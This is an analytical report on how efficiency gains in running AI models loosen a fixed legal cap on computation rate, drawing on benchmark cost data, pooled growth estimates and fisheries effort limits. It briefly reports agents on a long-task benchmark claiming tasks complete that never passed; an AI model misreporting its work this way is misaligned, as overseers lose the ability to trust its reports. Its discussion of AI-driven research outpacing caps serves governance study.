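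Newer chips also do more useful work per rated operation, because they have better memory and faster links to one another. A November 2026 summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their 8-bit computing speed grew 2.6-fold. Agent capacity per unit of rated speed therefore rose about 1.8-fold. If a similar change helped lower prices in the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, their efficiency estimate would still include it, because dividing by rated performance per dollar doesn't remove it. For a cap on operations performed, removing a factor of 1.8 would reduce their estimate from 3.2 to about 1.8. For a cap on rated capacity, that factor should stay in the estimate, because it lets the same rated capacity do more work.

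Developers also get some of the efficiency from extra training, through distillation and overtraining. Hosts' prices for open-weight models need not cover the cost of training them, so we can't tell from the data how much training each saving took. The threefold rate may depend on training budgets that keep growing, and it could slow if they stopped growing.

### Counting operations directly

For open-weight models, a researcher could replace prices with estimates of the number of operations per task. The developers publish the number of active parameters, and Epoch AI records how many tokens each model uses on a benchmark. On short texts, the FLOP per task is twice the product of these two numbers. Replacing the logarithm of price with the logarithm of FLOP per task in the regression that Gundlach and colleagues used would give an estimate of g that needs no correction for chips or markups.

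Calculating the computation per answer requires both the number of active parameters and the number of tokens. Suppose a 2024 model has 70 billion active parameters and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, which takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. A 2025 model has 5 billion active parameters but needs 4,000 tokens, which takes 4 × 10¹³ FLOP. Active parameters have fallen 14-fold, but operations have fallen only 3.5-fold because the newer model uses four times as many tokens.

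Researchers have done parts of this. The LessWrong post charts the fewest active parameters among models that reach a given MMLU-Pro score, which its authors consider a better measure of operations than price, but it doesn't multiply them by the number of tokens. When a reader asked about direct measurements of operations per token, the authors replied that they knew of none. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) tracks the smallest models that reach a given score, but it measures size in training FLOP, so its results can't be used to calculate g.

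For closed models, only the companies know how many FLOP each task takes. If they disclosed this, researchers could tell whether the steep fall in prices on the mock AIME came from competition or from efficiency. A regulator that enforced a cap on operations performed would have to collect much of this information anyway.

Assessing a cap on rated capacity requires different data, namely how much output a given chip produces over time. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* describes a benchmark that repeatedly tests serving software on many kinds of AI chip. Tracking one model on one chip isolates the gain from software, and running the same model on a newer chip adds the gain from hardware. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* describes a similar test that uses AI agents and reports output per chip, per megawatt and per dollar of rental.

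Better data would also help with questions beyond caps. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) modelled whether AI could keep accelerating its own development on a fixed stock of chips. The rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. Tadepalli considers the 3.22 figure the right kind of measure, but it rests on few models and a short period, so the paper pools it with three estimates from training to get about 2.5-fold a year.

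Even exact operation counts would not show whether two models with the same score are equally useful. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the measured efficiency gain may not carry over to real work.

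## Uneven gains across chat, narrow and long agentic tasks

Efficiency gains loosen a fixed cap on computation rate faster for some uses of AI than for others. Prices fall at different speeds depending on a task's subject and difficulty, and its length also matters. The best measurements cover exam questions and short programming exercises. Evidence is limited for agents that work alone for hours, and a finished task can take more computation even while each token gets cheaper.

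### Subject and difficulty

Roodman and Bye report that the price of a given score fell 13-fold a year, averaged across subjects. It fell 16- to 19-fold a year on mathematics problems, but only 7- to 10-fold on puzzles based on games.

Competition may explain part of mathematics' lead over science, because that lead almost disappears among open-weight models in Gundlach and colleagues' data.

The differences by difficulty look more solid. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 1.7-fold a year for the lowest scores and 31-fold for the highest. Prices of open-weight models also fell faster at higher scores, so shrinking markups can't fully explain the pattern. Shrinking markups may explain a sudden price drop among closed models that scored between 40% and 60%, because open-weight models show no such drop.

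The estimate for programming is the least certain and one of the steepest. Gundlach and colleagues estimate a 4.7-fold yearly fall in price on SWE-bench Verified, where an agent has to fix a real fault in a software project, but the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no gain. It drops to 1.6-fold when they include the weaker and more expensive models they had left out. Much of the bill on this test comes from agents rereading stored text. The researchers had no historical prices for stored text and used current ones, so their trend misses any change in what providers charge for it.

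The steep estimate comes from Aider, a set of 225 self-contained programming exercises. According to *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), the cheapest run that solved at least 60% of them cost $186.50 in December 2024 and $4.80 by August 2025, a 39-fold fall in eight months. The cost per exercise fell from 83 cents to 2 cents. The series probably starts when 60% was close to the best score available, and prices fall fastest at that stage.

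### Short answers and narrow systems

Efficiency gains come most easily in chat, because the model usually answers from a short text, a larger model can write as many training answers for distillation as the developer wants, and a user who gets a poor answer can ask again. Newer models also need fewer tokens for many questions. According to Epoch AI, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's o4-mini in April 2025 and about 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. The newer model's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold. If the higher price reflects a larger model, the number of operations also fell by much less than the number of tokens.

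Narrow systems, which do one job such as labelling photographs or transcribing speech, can't use all of the same techniques. A photo classifier, for example, has no written reasoning to shorten and no conversation to store. The 2.5-fold yearly gain that Aguirre cites for image recognition covers only training, so it is weak evidence of how much more efficient running such systems has become. The hundredfold speed-up of an audio model came from batching, which doesn't loosen a cap on operations performed.

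The cap Aguirre proposes would hardly constrain many narrow systems. ResNet-50, a widely used photo classifier from 2015, takes about 8 × 10⁹ FLOP per image. A system running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s could label about 12 billion photographs a second.

General-purpose models are now taking on some specialised jobs, but at much greater expense. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (Leet, Menon et al., 2026) tested nine such models on controlling a pair of robot arms to stack bowls, cap pens and do similar tasks. The lowest cost per completed step, including the cost of failures, fell from $2.36 with a model released on 9 July to $0.38 with one released on 2 September, a factor of 6.2 in 55 days. Only three models set a record for low cost, and they didn't perform equally well, so the figures don't track the price of a fixed level of performance. If the fitted trend continued for a year, the cost per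 step would fall more than 50,000-fold. The fastest set-up in the study, GPT-6 Astra on a premium service, cost $4.51 per step.

### Why long tasks take so much computation

Because an agent sends its whole history back to the model after each tool call, the amount of text grows much faster than the number of steps. If every step adds s tokens, the total sent over n steps is

s × (1 + 2 + … + n) = s × n × (n + 1) ÷ 2.

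At 2,000 tokens per step, an agent sends 420,000 tokens over 20 steps and about 6.5 million over 80, so four times as many steps means about 15 times as many tokens. Such an increase is realistic because, as *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes, repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80.

Caching removes most of the repeated work. With a perfect cache, the model processes each token only once, for a total of 40,000 tokens in the short run and 160,000 in the long one. But attention still compares each new token with all earlier ones. In Qwen3-32B, the dense model whose attention and parameter terms are equal at about 30,000 tokens, the short run would take about 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and the long one about 3.7 × 10¹⁶, almost nine times as much. Sparse attention would bring that ratio closer to four.

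*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured token use by running eight models four times on each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. On average, a problem took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a single-round question about code, and 1,200 times as many as a multi-turn chat about code. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one model examined in more detail, stored text was the largest part of the bill at every stage, even though an output token costs roughly 80 times as much as a stored one.

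Price is an especially poor guide to the computation behind agentic work because customers pay for stored tokens even though the model does no new parameter arithmetic for them. If a provider halved its charge for stored tokens, agentic tasks would become much cheaper without using fewer operations.

Agents also use computation for checking and for unproductive work. Testing and verification took up 17% of Sonnet 4.5's steps. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each problem by cost, accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest run to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive runs, agents repeatedly reopened and re-edited the same files. All the models used more tokens on problems that every model failed than on those every model solved. The difference was under half a million tokens for GPT-5 and about two million for Kimi-K2, so a model can save a lot of computation by stopping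 sooner on problems it can't solve, without being any better at the task.

Small models may also save less computation on long tasks, because errors accumulate. Suppose a large model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, while a distilled one gets 99% right using a tenth of the computation. On a single question they perform almost equally well. If one wrong step ruins a task, the large model finishes 90% of 100-step tasks and the small one 37%, so the small model's computational advantage per finished task shrinks from tenfold to about fourfold. At 300 steps the success rates are 74% and 5%, and the small model needs about 1.5 times as much computation per finished task as the large one. Real agents can notice and repair some of their errors, so the example overstates the loss, but repairs take extra steps. Epoch AI also suspects that models below a certain size can't have strong general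 agentic abilities, however they are distilled.

Random variation between runs makes these gains harder to measure. In Bai and colleagues' data, the largest of four runs typically used twice as many tokens as the smallest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) found a spread of only 1.34-fold when it repeated identical instructions, and no wording of them narrowed it. If a comparison uses only one run of each of a few tasks, an apparent gain could easily be due to chance.

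### What long tasks cost in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), which gave 15 models up to three hours on each of 77 tasks, such as repairing a climate-data program or reproducing a published experiment. A task counts as solved here if the agent earned at least 95% of the available credit.

| Model | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per solved task |
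|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan hy4 | 4.4 million | $3.71 | 15 | $19 |
| Kimi K3 | 16.2 million | $32.09 | 17 | about $145 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.5 million | $67.60 | 32 | about $163 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 39.4 million | $397.16 | 37 | $838 |

Tasks that a model never solved accounted for between 83% and 99% of its cost. Because the history keeps growing, the third hour took 51% of all spending but produced only 21% of the solutions. A solution found in that hour cost $708, compared with $90 in the first. Li and colleagues used list prices with no discount for stored text, so the real gap between the two hours is smaller. Agents were also bad at judging when to stop, since 92% of their reports that a task was complete came from runs that never passed.

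Two newer models used fewer tokens per task than their predecessors, but each attempt cost more. Kimi K3 used 17% fewer tokens than Kimi K2.6, released three months earlier, but cost 72% more. GLM-5.3 used 27% fewer than GLM-5.2 and cost 22% more. Both newer models performed better, so the cost per solved task may still have fallen. The three-hour time limit also affects the token counts, because a slow model can't process as many tokens in that time.

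Even when the token count is known, the computation is uncertain because it depends on how many tokens come from a cache. The Flash version of DeepSeek-V4, which has 13 billion active parameters, averaged 45.5 million tokens per task. Excluding attention, it would need about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to process them all from scratch, or about 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP if a cache supplied 95% of them.

These results are a snapshot, so they can't give a yearly rate. Neither can those of *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tested agents on long AI research tasks in June and July 2026 and found average costs between $3.90 and $89.90 per task.

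CatalystNeuro's company blog post *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* (2026) provides the closest thing to a trend. It reports that the cost of achieving a fixed score on Artificial Analysis' index fell from $1.22 per task in February 2026 to $0.022 in August, a 56-fold drop in under six months. That seems unusually fast, since the same post gives a drop of about thirtyfold over a full year. The cheap model may well have been GPT-5.6 Luna, in which case OpenAI's fivefold price cut in July accounts for part of the drop. Agentic tasks make up only about a third of the index, so a model can reach the same total score without being equally good at them.

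### Records that take more computation each year

Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of record scores rose 3- to 18-fold a year. The computation behind those scores has probably risen even faster, because a dollar bought about 30% more computation each year. If markups stayed the same, computation rose about 4- to 23-fold a year.

This can happen even while the computation needed for a fixed score falls. Suppose the best model this year scores 70% and needs 10¹⁶ FLOP per task. Next year, a more efficient model reaches 70% with 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, and a new best model reaches 80% with 4 × 10¹⁶. Under an unchanged cap, a company could then run five times as many copies of a 70% system as this year, but only a quarter as many copies of the best one.

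The last few points of performance can be very expensive. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.790 at $89.90 per task, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.772 at $16.50. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Astra solved five more tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol but cost about $25,000 more in total, or $5,000 per extra task. Most of that difference comes from price rather than observable computation, since Astra used only 18% more tokens but each cost five times as much.

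How much progress depends on higher spending also varies by subject. Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast the most cost-effective models improved with and without holding the price of running the test constant. Holding it constant slowed progress by about 50% on GPQA Diamond, 15% on the mock AIME and 20% on SWE-bench Verified, though the last figure again rests on 13 data points. A cap that stopped companies from using more computation per task might therefore slow progress in science much more than in mathematics.

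Researchers disagree about whether the costs of AI agents are rising faster than the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord read costs off one of METR's charts. GPT-5 cost about $13 per hour of human work on 45-minute tasks but $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Ord sees moderate evidence that even the cost per hour of human work is rising from model to model, but warns that the chart's prices for OpenAI's reasoning models were estimates and probably too high.

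His method also overstates the cost of a typical task, because it divides the budget a model needs for its hardest successes by the length of a task of medium difficulty. In METR's data, GPT-5's successful attempts at tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Successful attempts near each leading model's limit cost roughly 3% of what a person would cost, and that share shows no upward trend.

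Even on that more favourable reading, the cost per task rises at the frontier. *The Customer Is the Builder* estimates that time horizons have grown about 7.1-fold a year since 2023. If an agent's cost stays at a constant share of the human cost, the cost of the longest task it can manage also rises about sevenfold a year, which is within the range Gundlach and colleagues give for records.

### Tasks with no measurable rate

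An unchanged cap would thus loosen quickly for a service that answers short questions, and at an unknown speed for one that runs agents for hours. Aguirre's cap chiefly targets the long autonomous work these agents do, since it is meant to prevent a runaway in AI development.

For some of that work, g can't yet be calculated, because a model has a finite cost for a fixed score only if it can reach that score (METR, 2026). The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes an example from METR's own test of AI research, in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model that volunteers had already improved 33-fold. Each run could use up to $10,000. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1% and 1.5%. Human labour had cost roughly $2,500 for each 1%, and METR estimated that agents were cheaper only for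 budgets up to a limit between $0 and $3,300, depending on the model. Stronger models have come out since and may do much better.

Nobody can measure how much cheaper a 1% gain became between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, because GPT-5 never achieved one. A regulator could start measuring how fast the price falls only after some system had achieved the gain, and prices tend to fall fastest in the first months after that.

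## How quickly a fixed cap loosens

The best current estimate is that the useful work AI systems get from each FLOP grows about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, a cap fixed at 10²⁰ FLOP/s would after five years allow about as much useful work as a cap of 10²² FLOP/s would have allowed at the start. The yearly rate is very uncertain, however, and its range implies that the cap could loosen anywhere from 8-fold to 24,000-fold in five years.

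### Pooling four estimates

The 2.5-fold rate comes from Tadepalli, who measures growth in log points, the natural logarithm of the yearly factor, so

g = eʳ,

where r is the rate in log points a year. His figure for r is 0.92, and e^0.92 is about 2.5.

Tadepalli combined one estimate for inference with three estimates of how fast the computation needed for training falls. One comes from Erdil and Besiroglu's work on image recognition. Another comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the training computation needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months. The lowest comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who retrained old model designs with and without particular innovations and traced most of the progress to changes that help more as models get larger. Tadepalli excluded those changes and used only the remaining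 2.6-fold gain over eleven years.

| Estimate | What it measures | Log points a year | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | Inference, from open-weight prices on GPQA Diamond | 1.17 | 3.2 | 1/2 |
| Ho and colleagues | Training of language models | 0.99 | 2.7 | 1/6 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Training of image classifiers | 0.92 | 2.5 | 1/6 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training gains that don't depend on model size | 0.09 | 1.1 | 1/6 |

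The weighted average is

1.17 ÷ 2 + (0.99 + 0.92 + 0.09) ÷ 6 ≈ 0.92.

Tadepalli gave the inference estimate half the weight because it is the only one that measures the right quantity. The other three each cover about a decade and count operations directly instead of inferring them from prices.

His 95% range for r runs from 0.42 to 2.02, or from 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. He calculated it by averaging the uncertainty that each source reports for its own figure, which leaves out how much the sources disagree with one another. The lowest of the four estimates, 0.09, is well below the range, so the range may not extend low enough.

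The training estimates may also be too high for this purpose. Gundlach and colleagues note that a model's parameter count grows roughly with the square root of its training computation. If developers follow that pattern, a fourfold saving in training computation only halves the computation needed to run the model. Halving the three training rates in log points lowers the pooled rate to 0.75, or about 2.1-fold a year. But developers can depart from the pattern by training small models for longer, so this correction could be too large.

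### The cap after one, three and five years

The table applies the effective-cap formula, C(t) = C₀ × gᵗ, to a legal limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s.

| Yearly rate | After one year | After three years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1.5-fold) | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.5 × 10²⁰ | 8 × 10²⁰ |
| Central (2.5-fold) | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.6 × 10²¹ | 10²² |
| High (7.5-fold) | 7.5 × 10²⁰ | 4.3 × 10²² | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |

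At the central rate, the effective cap doubles about every nine months and grows tenfold in two and a half years. After five years, the roughly 100,000 H100s allowed under Aguirre's cap could do work that would have taken 10 million of them when the law took effect.

The high row is hard to believe over five years. If the whole gain came from smaller models, work that now takes 100 billion active parameters would take about 4 million. In the central row it would take one billion, which seems much more plausible. A gain of 7.5-fold a year could still hold for a year or two, and two years at that rate would loosen the cap more than three years at the central rate.

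The low row isn't an extreme case. For a cap on operations performed, the earlier correction for better memory and faster links between chips lowers the inference estimate from 3.2-fold to about 1.8-fold a year. At that rate, the cap loosens 19-fold in five years, compared with about 350-fold at the uncorrected rate.

These projections should not use the 13-fold yearly fall in prices that Roodman and Bye report, because that fall partly reflects cheaper chips and lower markups. Over five years, that rate would compound to about 370,000-fold, thousands of times the central projection.

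### Better results on a fixed budget

A company at the cap could also use the extra room to do harder work instead of more of the same. To estimate how much better models get without extra spending, Gundlach and colleagues fitted

logit(score) = α + β × t + γ × log(price) + error,

where t is time in years and price is the cost of running the whole test. They then fitted the same equation without the price term. With that term, β measures yearly progress at a fixed cost. Without it, β also includes the progress that came from spending more.

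These are their results for models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The last two columns convert the gains into scores for a system that starts at 50%.

| Test | Yearly gain in logits, any cost | Yearly gain in logits, fixed cost | Score after a year, any cost | Score after a year, fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 1.30 | 0.68 | 79% | 66% |
| Mock AIME | 2.60 | 2.20 | 93% | 90% |
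| SWE-bench Verified | 1.10 | 0.89 | 75% | 71% |

A gain of 0.68 logits multiplies the odds of a right answer by e^0.68, or about 1.97. This raises a system's accuracy from 50% to 66%. A system at 90% accuracy rises only to about 95%, but makes roughly half as many errors.

A fixed budget is a slightly looser limit than a fixed number of operations, because a dollar buys about 30% more computation each year. On GPQA Diamond, the price term implies that this extra computation adds about 0.06 logits. With the number of operations held constant, a score of 50% would rise to about 65% instead of 66%.

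Only the GPQA Diamond result shows a clear effect of spending. On the other two tests, adding the price term lowers the gain by less than the standard error of the gain without it. The effect on GPQA Diamond disappears when Gundlach and colleagues use only the models that set records, but there are only seven of them.

On the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run through the test did about as well as one that cost $1.00 had done three months earlier. On GPQA Diamond, progress among the cheapest models has levelled off.

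There is some evidence that the recent speed-up in AI progress depended on using more computation per answer. Epoch AI reports that its index of general capability has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason. In a separate analysis, it found a similar acceleration on three measures of progress but none on WeirdML V2, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools. These limits may explain the difference, but Epoch AI points out that developers also haven't focused their recent training on this kind of task. WeirdML V2 limits attempts rather than operations, so it is only a rough stand-in for a cap on computation rate.

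### Wider access and higher performance

Efficiency gains let more people and companies afford a given capability, and they let anyone with a fixed amount of computation reach a higher capability. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect. Tucker and colleagues drew the same distinction earlier, for models that learn from less data, in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

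Pilz and colleagues distinguish a performance effect from an access effect in training, and the distinction also applies to an inference cap. Let fₜ(C) be the best performance available in year t from a computation rate C. With the cap fixed at C₀, the performance effect is the rise in fₜ(C₀) over time. The access effect is the fall in the C needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Aguirre's two thresholds show how large the access effect could be. His ban starts at 100 times the computation rate at which companies must report a system, and the central projection for efficiency gains over five years is also 100-fold. After five years, a system just below the reporting threshold could do what only a system at the legal limit could do at the start.

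The performance effect matters more for the runaway that Aguirre wants to prevent, because it lets systems at the cap do things that no system could do when the law took effect.

A cap would also affect who stays ahead. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and to widen their lead by increasing their spending faster than everyone else. A binding cap would prevent them from using that money to run ever larger systems. Smaller companies could then grow until they reached the same limit, after which the leaders could stay ahead only through better algorithms and training. The leaders' advantage would also shrink on tasks where performance is already near its maximum. Classifiers of handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further efficiency gains mostly help others catch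 up.

### What could speed up the gains

The main reason to expect faster progress is that AI systems increasingly do the research that makes AI more efficient. As systems become more efficient, the same chips provide more research labour, which can produce further gains.

Tadepalli argues that, with a fixed stock of chips and a fixed human staff, this loop would keep accelerating only if two conditions hold. First, each doubling of the total research done so far must at least double efficiency. His central estimate is that it multiplies efficiency by 2.1, but the uncertainty is wide, and the condition holds in only 56% of his simulations. Second, AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough, which happens in 85% of simulations. Both conditions hold in 49%, though he warns against reading that as the probability of an explosion.

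Tadepalli's model already assumes a fixed amount of computation, and neither condition depends on how large that amount is. In the model, a lower cap would shrink the AI research workforce and delay the acceleration, but it wouldn't prevent it. Slower efficiency progress would prevent it, and at the central estimate, a reduction of about 6% in the returns to efficiency research would be enough.

AI already appears to make researchers considerably more productive. Anthropic reported that its contributors merge eight times as much code a day as they did before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this means coding agents alone more than double an individual Anthropic researcher's output.

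If total research effort doubled overnight and researchers didn't duplicate one another's work, the rate of efficiency progress in Tadepalli's model would at first double in log points, from 2.5-fold to about 6.3-fold a year. It would then gradually fall back unless effort kept growing faster than before. But the model leaves out the chips researchers need for experiments. If experiments are the bottleneck, doubling everyone's output of code would speed up progress by much less.

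A cap could itself encourage efficiency research. Companies already have good reason to save computation because they pay for it. A company at the cap would have a stronger reason, since it could no longer buy more computation and would have to save some to serve more customers. If the cap limited operations performed, engineers would probably work less on keeping chips busier and more on shortening models' reasoning, which would gain them far more.

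Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, thinks it plausible that strict limits on computation would push researchers towards methods that take little computation to develop and suit smaller systems. DeepSeek, the usual example, built DeepSeek-V3 with restricted access to hardware, and *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) cites the model as a sign that better algorithms can still bring a developer close to the frontier. It is only one case, and DeepSeek could draw on published research from companies with far more chips. If a cap bound every leading company, none of them could draw on the research of a less restricted rival.

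### What could slow them down

Past efficiency gains came from a fast-growing research workforce. Tadepalli estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. When effort grows that quickly, all past research equals only about 1.2 years of work at the current pace.

If staff stopped growing and AI added no labour, five more years of work would multiply the total by about 5.3. In Tadepalli's model, again assuming no duplicated work, efficiency would rise about sixfold instead of a hundredfold. The central projection therefore assumes that human staff, AI labour or both keep expanding rapidly. Ideas may also get harder to find. Tadepalli notes that developers have already made some of the easiest gains, such as removing duplicate text from training data.

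*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), a forum post, goes further and argues that the headline rates don't come from a steady flow of better algorithms. It roughly estimates that improvements to the core learning method since the transformer raised efficiency less than tenfold from 2018 to early 2026, or about 30% a year. Tuning software to particular chips can add another 3- to 20-fold gain, depending on how inefficient the software was at first, but such gains are limited.

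The post checks these estimates against nanochat, a small language model that matches GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train and nanochat $73, a 600-fold fall in seven years. The post attributes a factor of 6 to cheaper hardware, 5 to better learning methods, 2.5 to software tuning and 8 to better data. Without the hardware factor, the fall is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. The split is guesswork and the comparison covers training rather than inference, but the total is hard to reconcile with the higher estimates of efficiency progress.

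The same post accepts the estimate that inference efficiency improves about threefold a year, but attributes most of the gain to distillation. If that is right, an inference cap would loosen more slowly once a training cap stopped companies from building better teacher models. The post does not measure distillation's share, so the size of the slowdown is unknown.

Overtraining also depends on growing training budgets. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting inference computation tenfold takes 10 to 100 times as much training computation. To cut inference computation 2.5-fold each year by overtraining alone, a developer would have to increase training computation 2.5- to 6.3-fold every year, which a cap on training computation would soon prevent.

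A training cap could also end the efficiency gains that come from making models larger. Suppose transformers were 10 times as efficient as the previous design at the model sizes of 2018, and 100 times as efficient at the sizes of 2025. Measured efficiency would then improve tenfold over that period even if nobody had changed the algorithm. According to Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, changes whose benefit grows with scale account for a factor of 2,700 out of 6,930 in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023. If models stopped getting larger, future progress might be closer to the much slower progress that came from the other changes.

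A training cap would do less to stop researchers from finding new methods. Barnett listed 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation used to develop each. The original transformer experiments took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, and nine of the innovations took almost no computation. Researchers could still have developed half of the 36 if they had been limited to the computation used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s.

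Those figures leave out failed experiments and later tests on larger models, so the work behind the innovations took more computation than Barnett counted. Researchers under a cap, however, would use their computation more carefully. His list also covers only the first stage of training, so it excludes most work on distillation and reasoning.

However, the computation behind each innovation is rising. Among innovations that took a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that continues, the typical one will take about 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, and Barnett thinks a cap at that level might slow progress. MIRI's treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. But Barnett's figure is the total for all the experiments behind an innovation, so each run could still be within the limit. Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is a thousand times higher.

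Since limits on computation probably won't stop efficiency research, some proposals would restrict the research directly. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, cites estimates that the training computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and concludes that governments would probably need such restrictions to hold AI progress back for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview the fairly small number of people able to advance the field. But if AI systems could do the research themselves, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective, and the systems could keep finding better algorithms without any new large training run.

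## What fishing effort limits show about capping inputs

Managers of many fisheries have for decades limited inputs such as boats, days at sea, engine power or net size, without limiting the catch itself. These inputs determine the amount of fishing a fleet can do, which researchers call "effort". As boats and equipment improve, the same effort catches more fish, a gradual rise known as technological creep. It is far slower than the efficiency gains in AI, but it has gone on long enough to show how an industry responds when the law limits one input, and what managers have to do to keep the limit effective.

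### The catch equation

Biologists relate catch to effort with a simple equation, which Hoyle (2024) gives in *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, a review for the Indian Ocean Tuna Commission:

catch = catchability × effort × stock density

Catchability is the share of the stock that one unit of effort removes. Under an inference cap, the permitted FLOP/s correspond to effort and inference efficiency to catchability.

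Suppose 100 boats may each fish for 150 days a year, or 15,000 boat-days in all, and each catches 400 kilograms a day. The fleet lands 6,000 tonnes. If catchability rises by 3% a year and the stock stays the same, the same boat-days bring in about 8,100 tonnes after ten years. To keep the catch at 6,000 tonnes, managers would have to cut effort to about 11,200 boat-days. Scherrer and Galbraith (2020) use this rule in *Regulation strength and technology creep play key roles in global long-term projections*, a modelling study of the world's fisheries. They recalculate permitted effort every year as

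permitted effort = target fishing mortality ÷ catchability,

where fishing mortality is the rate at which fishing removes the stock.

The amount of creep depends on the unit the law uses to measure effort. Hoyle gives the example of a crew that sets its nets more often each day. This raises the crew's catchability if the law limits days at sea, but gains it nothing if the law limits the number of sets. Similarly, a provider that keeps its chips busier can do more computation under a cap on rated capacity, but not under a cap on operations performed.

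Managers also have to know which features of a boat affect its catch. *Impact of technological creep on fishing effort and fishing mortality* (Marchal, Andersen and colleagues, 2007) used interviews to trace changes in French, Danish and Basque fleets. It found that features missing from the usual records of effort, such as crew size, gear type and the length of net used each day, may substantially affect catch rates.

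### How fast catching power rises

In 2019, Deng Palomares and Daniel Pauly reviewed 51 estimates of creep and found that catching power rose by about 2% a year on average, according to the University of British Columbia, where both work. At that rate it doubles every 35 years, so ten boats then have the catching power that 20 had at the start. Eigaard and colleagues found a higher average of 3.2% in 2014, as Hoyle reports.

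The length of a study strongly affects its result. Palomares and Pauly fitted the formula

yearly creep in % = 13.8 × (years covered)^−0.511,

which gives about 4.3% for a ten-year study and 1.3% for one that covers a century. They suggest that researchers often publish short studies because an effective new device has just arrived, so these studies capture unusually fast periods. Estimates of falling AI prices have a similar weakness when they start just after a model reaches a new level of performance.

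But *The risk of underestimating long-term fisheries creep*, another 2020 paper by Scherrer and Galbraith, argues that estimates from the long studies may be too low. According to Hoyle, long studies tend to miss equipment that owners add to existing boats and knowledge that crews build up. Statistical studies can include only changes that someone recorded, and fleets rarely record every small improvement.

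Global estimates also vary. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* puts average creep at 3.5% a year, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* simulated twentieth-century fishing and found that a rate of about 5% best reproduced the growth in global catches. At that rate, catchability would rise roughly tenfold in 50 years. Hoyle points out that part of the 5% comes from efficient fishing methods displacing inefficient ones, which studies of a single method leave out. The broader figure is probably fairer for a comparison with AI, because g also includes the gain from replacing an old model with a better one.

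Creep continues after a device is installed, because crews take time to learn to use it. In Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery, a GPS receiver alone raised a trawler's catching power by 4%. A boat that also had a plotter, which draws its track on a chart, gained 7% in the first year of use, 9% in the second and 12% in the third.

### Australia's Northern Prawn Fishery

The same fishery is one of the best documented cases of a fleet under effort limits. It covers 780,000 square kilometres off Australia's northern coast, where trawlers catch mainly tiger and banana prawns. The Australian Fisheries Management Authority (AFMA) regulates it. The number of licences fell from 302 in 1985 to 132 in 2000 and 52 in 2007, according to AFMA's *Northern Prawn Fishery Harvest Strategy 2024* (2024). Some owners sold their licences in voluntary buybacks, some left as the industry restructured, and the government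 compulsorily acquired other licences.

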